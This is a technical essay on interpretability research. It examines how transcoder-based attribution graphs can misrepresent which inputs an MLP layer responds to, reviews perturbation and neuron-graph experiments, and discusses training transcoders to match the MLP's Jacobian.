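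The correct graph wouldn't explain the conjunction either, because it would trace g back to whatever the head copied without explaining why the head attended there. Ameisen and colleagues list this as a major limitation of their method, and in some of their examples it made the graphs nearly useless. The transcoder's graph is still wrong about the MLP, whose output wouldn't change if we removed a₁ from its input after attention had run. But that graph may look better than the correct one, because it includes the two inputs that ultimately matter.

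The two examples contain three kinds of error. A graph can include a false edge from a source to which the MLP doesn't respond, such as c in Example A. It can also lack an edge from a source to which the MLP does respond, such as a₁ in the same example. Or it can place a computation in the wrong layer, as Example B does by moving the conjunction from attention to the MLP. An error node doesn't reveal these mistakes because it only adds back the difference between the MLP's and the transcoder's outputs on the prompt, which is zero in both examples. It also has no incoming edges that could correct the transcoder's edges.

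Cross-layer transcoders can put computations in the wrong layer in another way, because one feature can write to many later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model of Boolean logic whose true circuit is known. The transcoder can replace a multi-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits that gives the same behaviour.

Ameisen and colleagues describe a possible real case. When the model completes "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from single-layer transcoders has a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer graph collapses them into features at layer 1. This makes the graph much easier to read but hides a stage in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the cross-layer graph is unfaithful if the original model also has that stage.

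### How errors build up along a path

Explaining a behaviour usually means following several edges in a row. Suppose that at each step a fifth of a feature's incoming credit arrives through false edges. After we trace back three steps, 51% of the credit has followed only correct edges. After seven steps, as in the Copenhagen path, that share falls to 21%. This is only a rough guide, because real errors may differ in size from step to step and some may cancel.

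Ameisen and colleagues report that, for one prompt (an analogy about capital cities), the average path length is 3.7 steps in the single-layer graph and 2.3 in the cross-layer graph. If the error per step were the same in both graphs, the shorter paths would keep 60% of the credit on correct edges, compared with 44% for the longer ones. But a single cross-layer edge can stand for several layers of the original computation, so its error may well be larger.

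When a false edge shows c as a cause, the graph also includes the nodes upstream of c, and that part of the graph may be accurate. The reader then sees a detailed and mostly correct account of something that does not affect the MLP's output.

Pruning can make this worse. Ameisen and colleagues rank nodes by their total influence on the output, counting indirect paths, and by default keep those that account for about 80% of it. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes. The ranking uses the transcoder's edges, so if the transcoder understates a source's effect, pruning may remove that source.

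### What the perturbation tests found

In one test of their graphs on an 18-layer language model, Ameisen and colleagues used 20 prompts, ablated each feature in the graph, and recorded how much each later feature's activation changed. They compared these changes with the graph's influence values for each pair of features. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical.

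Like the steering experiments discussed earlier, this test can confirm a false edge, because each later feature's activation depends on its own encoder. To expose the error, we have to look at something that takes the MLP's own output as input.

Their second test, described earlier, applies the same perturbation to the original model and the replacement model and compares the changes at later layers. For perturbations of upstream features, the changes one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Across other layers and kinds of perturbation, the cosine similarity one layer later was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8.

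The predicted direction of the change became gradually less accurate further downstream, while the predicted size could become badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that the predictions are reasonably good for a few layers and much worse after many. Single-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosine similarities and lower squared error after one layer, but the error of the largest ones grew slightly faster over several layers.

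It is hard to tell how much of this error comes from wrong input dependence, because the published averages are too coarse to distinguish omitted effects from effects credited to the wrong source. Suppose the original model's change is (0.8, 0.6). A replacement that predicts (0.8, 0) gets the first component right and omits the second, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.8 and a normalised squared error of 0.36. A replacement that predicts (1, 0) also overstates the first component, yet its cosine similarity is the same and its error is only slightly higher, at 0.4.

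Other differences between the models affect the result too:

- The original model recalculates its normalisation factors after the perturbation, but the replacement model keeps the old ones. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this explains much of the error in size.
- A large perturbation can switch features on or off, so a transcoder whose Jacobian matched the MLP's exactly at the starting point could still fail.
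- After the first layer, each transcoder receives an input that already contains earlier errors. Its response may be wrong even if it processes that input as the MLP would.

All three can make the agreement look worse than the transcoders' input dependence warrants. The residual stream has the opposite effect because it carries the perturbation itself into both results, which can make unrelated responses look similar, as in the earlier example. The result one layer later is therefore weak evidence that the transcoder responds to the right inputs.

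Ameisen and colleagues use coarser tests in their case studies. They usually steer several related features at once, try a range of layers, and keep the layer with the largest effect. They often have to push a feature to a negative multiple of its original activation before the model's answer changes. These experiments can support the broad outline of a circuit, but they don't test the weight of each edge.

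### Addition as a real case

Addition is easier to check than most behaviours because researchers can run every two-digit problem and plot when a feature fires. For 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues' graph has one path for the final digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. On the final-digit path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a lookup-table feature, which fires when the two numbers end in those digits and promotes sums ending in 5. The size paths give a value of roughly 92, which combines with the final digit to give 95.

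Suppressing the feature for a final 6 also suppressed the lookup-table feature, but left the size paths mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if both final digits were 9. Suppressing the feature for a final 9 gave 91, though the same reasoning would predict 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against overinterpreting such numbers.

They also explain why a transcoder needs lookup-table features. A feature's input, before its nonlinearity, is a sum of contributions from the two numbers, so

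h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

where h(x, y) is the feature's input for the problem x + y. If the feature fires for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both terms on the left exceed its threshold, so at least one term on the right must too. The feature therefore also fires for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, and can't detect "the sum is 5" in one step.

Ameisen and colleagues say the same restriction applies to their model's neurons. But it doesn't apply to gated neurons, which multiply two such sums. Suppose a neuron's gate is x + y − 4.5 and its other factor is 5.5 − x − y. If x and y are whole numbers, the neuron's activation is positive only when x + y = 5. A transcoder trained on that neuron's layer would need several features to do what the neuron does alone, and a lookup table would be one way to do this. So in a gated model, lookup-table features could come from the transcoder's form rather than the model's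 own method.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B, which has gated MLPs, answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. It found that the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using its ordinary base-10 addition, and then converts 14 to February. The features the model uses for the sum have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than 12. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 of the 14,336 neurons in the layer 18 MLP.

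Shabalin and Piotrowski then looked for the same mechanism in three transcoders for that layer, two of them open-source. The 28 neurons write into a 16-dimensional subspace, and Shabalin and Piotrowski selected features whose decoder directions keep at least 40% of their length when projected onto it. In the wider open-source transcoder, 87 of about 131,000 features qualified. Of these, 63 had decoder directions that closely matched one of the neurons, and 24 matched less well. Removing different groups' contributions to the MLP's output gave these results:

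| Removed at layer 18 | Addition accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The 63 closely matched features | 75.2% |
| The other 24 features | no noticeable change |

The main text of the preprint attributes the fall to 30.6% to neuron features, but the appendix gives that number for all 87 features. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider the 24 less closely matched features artifacts of incomplete training, since removing them alone has no effect. But removing them after the other 63 lowers the figure by another 45 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with that view. The model may still be able to choose the right answer after losing a small part of the signal, but not once most of it is gone. In that case, the 24 features do contribute to the signal.

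The experiment shows that the 87 features together write much of what Llama needs for addition, but not that they read the right inputs, because the ablation removes only their outputs. The shortcut feature in Example A would pass the same test, since removing its output would remove everything the MLP writes.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also provide some evidence about the inputs. Across all pairs of numbers from 1 to 99, the activations of the 63 closely matched features had an average correlation of 0.78 with those of their neurons. We would expect this if the features computed the same thing as the neurons, but a feature that redoes earlier work, as in Example B, would also fire on the right problems.

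The Llama result also doesn't show that the lookup-table features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are wrong. The two models may add differently, and the Haiku graphs use cross-layer transcoders while the Llama graphs use single-layer ones. The descriptions may also be compatible, because a feature for numbers ending in 6 repeats with a period of 10. A fairer test would be to build both kinds of graph for the same model and compare their edges with the MLP's responses.

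### Graphs built from the MLP's own neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built attribution graphs directly from MLP neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, the paper found that in some settings these circuits were as sparse and faithful as those built from learned features. Neurons are part of the original model, so a neuron graph uses their actual input directions rather than others that happen to work on the training data. In Example A, the graph would have edges from a₁, a₂ and a₃, but not from c.

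Neuron graphs still require the analyst to choose how to divide credit, because a gated neuron multiplies two values. If both values are 2 and the gate is well open, the activation is about 4. Multiplying each value by the neuron's sensitivity to it gives 4 for each, or 8 in total, which is twice the actual activation. Halving both shares corrects the total, but this is a convention for assigning credit, and a small change to the input would still have its full, unhalved effect.

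Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neuron graphs with transcoder graphs on 30 prompts for Gemma 3 4B, using the replacement score, which is the share of influence on the output that the graph traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. With 10 to 100 active units per token, Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than neurons, but Shabalin and Piotrowski's own TopK transcoders did not. A graph that includes every neuron has a score of 1 but is far too large to read.

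A graph with a higher replacement score can have less accurate edges. Suppose we allow only one active unit in Example A, and the model's output depends on the sum of the three MLP outputs. A neuron graph could include only one of the three neurons and would have to assign the other two thirds of the influence to an error node, so it would score 1/3. The transcoder's graph would score 1, even though its edge into the layer would be wrong. The neuron graph's only edge into the layer would be right, and its lower score would show that the graph is incomplete.

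The two kinds of graph are easiest to compare in late layers, where many transcoder features copy individual neurons. In graphs pruned to ten features per token, these neuron-copying features make up 60% of the nodes in the last third of Gemma 3 4B but only 13% in the first third. Most transcoder nodes in early layers therefore have no single neuron to compare with, so the analyst has to compare groups of units.

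Neuron graphs can also help researchers find units that affect behaviour. Shabalin and Piotrowski used one to look for the causes of distress in Gemma 3 27B's replies after users repeatedly told it that its answers to impossible puzzles were wrong. They selected 41 neurons and multiplied their output weights by −4. The share of conversations rated at least 5 out of 10 for distress fell from 66% to 31%, while scores on two standard benchmarks didn't change. Like the addition experiment, this tests what the units write but not the edges leading into them.

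### Checks before trusting an edge

We should first compare J_TC s with J_MLP s for every substantial source s, on the prompt that the graph describes. This includes sources with no edge into the layer, because inspecting the graph's existing edges can't reveal missing ones.

Next, we can freeze attention, weaken the source in steps, and record the MLP's own output at each step. A test that only deletes the source misses the shortcut in Example A.

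Repeating the experiment with attention free to change can show where a computation happens. If a source matters only when attention is free to change, like a₁ in Example B, it affects the MLP through attention, so a direct edge from it into the MLP layer is false.

A neuron graph of the same prompt provides a further check on edges that pass these tests, particularly in late layers. Rebuilding the original graph with a transcoder trained from another random seed is also worthwhile. If an edge disappears, it probably depends more on the training run than on the MLP, though an edge that remains could still be a shortcut.

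## Does training a transcoder on the MLP's Jacobian help?

Jacobian matching adds the difference between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's to the transcoder's training loss. Olah tried this on a toy layer, where it removed a feature from the transcoder that the layer didn't have. Nobody appears to have published a trial on a language model, so the support for the method comes from the toy experiment and from calculations like the ones below.

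### A feature for one repeated input

Olah's toy layer returns the absolute value of each input coordinate, which two ReLUs compute exactly:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

The inputs are sparse, with each coordinate usually zero and otherwise a random value between −1 and 1. The transcoder trains with a tanh sparsity penalty, which approximates the number of active features. Olah's transcoders used their spare capacity to learn duplicate features under a plain L1 penalty, but with the tanh penalty they learn almost exactly the two expected features per coordinate.

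Olah then repeats one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), so that it makes up a fixed share of the data. With a share of just 5%, the transcoder learns an extra feature of the form

p · ReLU(w p·x − b)

which Olah calls a datapoint feature. For example, with w = 1 and b = 2, it fires only when x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is above 2, and at p it writes exactly p. The features for the first three coordinates rotate so that they stay silent at p. The transcoder has memorised an input that the layer treats like any other.

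To measure this, Olah takes each feature's contribution to the output at p, which we can call c, and computes

ReLU(c·p̂ − max(c₁, c₂, c₃))

where p̂ is p scaled to length 1. The total over all features is the transcoder's memorisation. An ordinary feature that writes (1, 0, 0) has c·p̂ = 0.58 and a maximum of 1, so it scores 0. The datapoint feature writes (1, 1, 1) and scores 1.73 − 1 = 0.73. Olah calls the measure crude. It looks only at what a feature writes, so a feature that read x₁ alone but wrote (1, 1, 1) would also score 0.73.

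A rough calculation suggests why memorisation depends on the product of repetition and sparsity pressure. At p, the faithful transcoder has three active features and the memorising one has one. If λ is the penalty per active feature and p makes up a fraction r of the data, memorising lowers the average penalty by about 2λr. However, the rotated features make mistakes on other inputs. A feature such as ReLU(x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃) is inactive at p and correct when only x₁ is on, but it returns 0 instead of 0.4 when x₁ is 0.4 and x₂ is 0.8. Memorising lowers the total loss when 2λr exceeds the loss added by these mistakes.

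### Why a penalty on derivatives removes it

The layer's Jacobian at p is diagonal, with ones for the first three coordinates. The other coordinates are at the kink of the absolute value, where software usually sets the slope of a ReLU to zero. The datapoint feature with w = 1 has a three-by-three block of ones, because all three inputs affect each output. Its output at p matches the layer's exactly, but the squared difference between the Jacobians is 6.

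Output error can't correct this, because it constrains the Jacobian only along directions in which the inputs vary. *NAE* (2026) shows the same for autoencoders. The copies of p are all identical, so only the rare ordinary inputs near p constrain the slope there.

Olah's loss adds the missing constraint:

β‖J_MLP(x) − J_TC(x)‖²

where β sets its weight. In practice Olah estimates it with random vectors. The penalty improved the memorisation measure dramatically and removed the datapoint feature, although the features for the three repeated coordinates stayed slightly rotated. A squared penalty could leave a remainder like this, because it is almost flat near zero and even a weak pull from the sparsity penalty would outweigh it there. Olah doesn't test that explanation or discuss what the penalty costs in output error.

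Memorising p lowers the loss by 2λr, but the new term raises it by 6βr. Both amounts scale with repetition, so once β is above λ/3, repeating p more often can't make this feature reduce the total loss. A different slope would lower the mismatch, but only to 2 at best with one active feature and 1 with two. If β is greater than λ, any solution with fewer than three active features at p therefore adds more to the loss than it removes.

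The penalty also has to switch the silent features back on. It can't do this at p, because a ReLU feature that is silent there contributes nothing to the Jacobian and receives no gradient. The gradient probably comes from ordinary inputs instead. When only x₁ is on, the rotated feature above gives the right output, but its Jacobian row is (1, −½, −½) instead of (1, 0, 0). The penalty pushes this row toward (1, 0, 0), and a feature with that row fires at p. The datapoint feature is then redundant, and keeping it would make the output too large.

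The same arithmetic applies to the earlier examples. In Example B, a feature can read g or redo the conjunction that produced it, and the ordinary loss is the same either way. The Jacobian penalty adds 3βt² on tokens where both inputs are on, so any positive β favours reading g. In Example A, the shortcut lowers the sparsity penalty, so β has to be large enough to outweigh that reduction, about 0.21λ if the sparsity penalty is decoder-weighted. A TopK transcoder that can use only two features in Example A has to get one output wrong to match the Jacobian better. It will do so on the all-on inputs once β exceeds 0.2 times the weight on output error.

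### How a transcoder can game the penalty

Olah warns of gradient masking, a problem known from research on adversarial attacks, in which a model learns to manipulate its own gradients. A transcoder can do this with features that have large weights and very negative biases. These features barely fire, so they add little to an L1 penalty, but they contribute fully to the Jacobian.

Suppose we keep the datapoint feature ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and add three more:

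- ReLU(x₂ + x₃ − 1.99), which subtracts from output 1
- ReLU(x₁ + x₃ − 1.99), which subtracts from output 2
- ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.99), which subtracts from output 3

At p each of the three faint features has an activation of 0.01, so the outputs fall only from 1 to 0.99. But their slopes cancel every off-diagonal entry, and the transcoder's Jacobian matches the layer's exactly. The transcoder still has the memorised feature, and at a nearby input such as (0.98, 0.98, 0.98) those faint features are off and the two Jacobians differ again.

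This version has four active features and the faithful one has three, yet this version's decoder-weighted L1 penalty is lower, at 1.76 compared with 3. Olah found that a tanh penalty helps significantly, because it is closer to a count. But at the steepness Shabalin and Piotrowski use for their JumpReLU transcoders, the penalty would still be lower for the gamed version, at about 1.12 compared with 3. The tanh would have to be about 20 times steeper to reverse the order, and even fainter activations could then make the gamed version's penalty lower again. A TopK limit counts a faint feature in full, so it is harder to game this way.

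Olah also suggests penalising the size of each active feature's contribution to the Jacobian. This size is the length of the feature's encoder direction times the length of its decoder direction. The penalty works in this example because it would be 7.24 for the gamed version and 3 for the faithful one.

Another defence is to compare the transcoder's output with the MLP's at slightly noisy inputs. As Srinivas and Fleuret showed for distillation, this is equivalent to matching Jacobians when the noise is small. With somewhat larger noise, the three faint features would keep switching off, and the mismatch hidden by them would show up as output error. The MLP is available throughout training, so we can compute its true output at any input.

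### Cost, and what to match

Each random vector requires another pass through the MLP's weights, so the computation needed for the penalty grows in proportion to the number of vectors. For Gemma 3 4B, the encoder of a transcoder with 262,000 features needs more than eight times as many multiplications as that pass to compute which features fire. A single vector per token would therefore be a modest addition, but ten would require more multiplications than the encoder's forward pass.

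One random vector is probably enough, because averaging over a batch of 32,768 tokens (the size Shabalin and Piotrowski use) would reduce even a per-token error as large as the mean to about 0.6% of the mean. We could also apply the penalty less often. *Controlling Transient Amplification Improves Long-horizon Rollouts* (2026), which trains networks to predict how a system evolves, uses one random vector for a different Jacobian penalty and applies it to only 25 samples in every fifteenth batch.

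Training on derivatives can also be unstable. *LACE-S* (2026), a paper on carbon emissions from power grids, warns that a Jacobian loss makes backpropagation slower and less accurate because it adds second derivatives. To address this, the paper introduces the loss terms in stages. A ReLU transcoder mostly avoids the second-derivative problem because its slopes are constant while the set of active features stays the same. However, the constant slopes also mean that the penalty gives no gradient to the biases, which help determine which features are active.

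It is less clear what the transcoder should match. A transcoder with few active features can't match the Jacobian perfectly, and Olah doesn't want it to, because of superposition. A strong penalty would push the transcoder to activate more features, or to use its active features for the directions the MLP responds to most, which may not be the ones that matter for a circuit. We could instead draw the vectors from what earlier attention heads and features write into the residual stream. The penalty would then train the transcoder on the comparison that an attribution graph depends on, although nobody appears to have tried this either.

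Olah asks readers to treat the note like preliminary results a colleague shares for a few minutes at a lab meeting. He says in the acknowledgements that several colleagues have thought extensively about how these ideas relate to real models, but he doesn't include that work in the note.

### Earlier uses of derivatives in training

Networks were trained on derivatives before transcoders existed. Sobolev training, which Czarnecki and colleagues proposed in 2017, fits a network to a target function's derivatives as well as its values. Srinivas and Fleuret's 2018 work on distillation uses derivatives as extra information to help the student give the right outputs. A transcoder's outputs may already be good, and matching derivatives is meant to give it the right input dependence.

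*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* trains sparse autoencoders to make the Jacobian between input and output features sparse, rather than to match the MLP's Jacobian. On several GPT-2-style models, this greatly reduced the number of active connections between these features while preserving the models' performance about as well as ordinary sparse autoencoders do. The connections stayed dense when the method was applied to randomly initialised copies of the models, which suggests that the sparsity comes from what the models learned.

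These experiments show that training with a Jacobian term is practical on small language models. But a sparse Jacobian isn't necessarily faithful. In Example A, the Jacobians of the MLP and the shortcut each have three nonzero entries at the all-on input, so a penalty on the number of connections would be the same for both.

### Starting from the MLP's neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski tried a simpler method, which they call neuron initialisation, to bring a transcoder closer to its MLP. They set each feature's encoder direction to the input direction of a randomly chosen neuron, added 10% noise, set the decoder to zero, and trained as usual. On layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the share of features whose encoder has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with a neuron rose from 11% to 92%.

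Most of that increase existed before training, since features in these TopK transcoders often stay close to where they start. The decoders start at zero, so they are a better test of what training adds. The preprint's main text reports that 93% of them also end up above 0.5, but an appendix shows only about 30% of features closely aligned on both sides. The appendix appears to use a threshold of 0.6, which may explain part of the difference.

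Shabalin and Piotrowski did measure Jacobian alignment afterwards, and it barely changed. They also tested two stronger interventions. Neuron feature transcoders assign each feature to a parent neuron and let it fire only when that neuron is among the most active. Sparse neuron reconstruction starts from neuron initialisation and adds a loss that pulls each feature's encoder and decoder towards a combination of four neurons. All four transcoders below have 32 active features per token:

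| Training method | Activations from features aligned with a neuron on both sides | FVU | KL divergence | Jacobian alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random initialisation | 9% | 0.195 | 1.29 | 0.225 |
| Neuron initialisation | 30% | 0.209 | 1.16 | 0.238 |
| Neuron feature transcoder | 63% | 0.221 | 1.15 | 0.230 |
| Sparse neuron reconstruction | 69% | 0.213 | 1.38 | 0.232 |

With neuron initialisation, the transcoder can account for 5.7% of the MLP's squared Jacobian norm, up from 5.1%. Shabalin and Piotrowski give no spread across seeds, so the gain may be noise. Doubling the number of active features to 64, with random initialisation, raised the share accounted for by about four times as much.

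This is surprising, given that neuron features account for nearly all of the alignment in the Gemma Scope transcoders. One reason may be that a similarity of 0.6 on each side is a loose match, giving a similarity of only 0.36 in the Jacobian. The extra neuron features may also be largely redundant. In a randomly initialised transcoder of about the same width, with 64 active features, 93% of neurons already have a feature whose decoder matches them above 0.7. Making more features resemble neurons also doesn't ensure that the right ones fire on a given token, or that they respond with the right strength.

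### What a trial on a language model would need

None of these interventions trains on the Jacobian. Lindsey and colleagues also used it only to score their finished replacement layers. A first trial needn't take much compute, since Shabalin and Piotrowski trained most of their single-layer TopK transcoders in about three hours on one H200 GPU. Adding the penalty to the same setup at several values of β would show how much it improves alignment and how much it worsens output error and feature readability.

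The comparison should hold the number of active features fixed, because adding features raises alignment without any change in the loss. It should also include a test that training doesn't optimise directly, because once Jacobian alignment is part of the loss, a high alignment score could come from gradient masking. One test that would be much harder to game is to weaken the output of an earlier attention head in steps and compare how the MLP and the transcoder respond.
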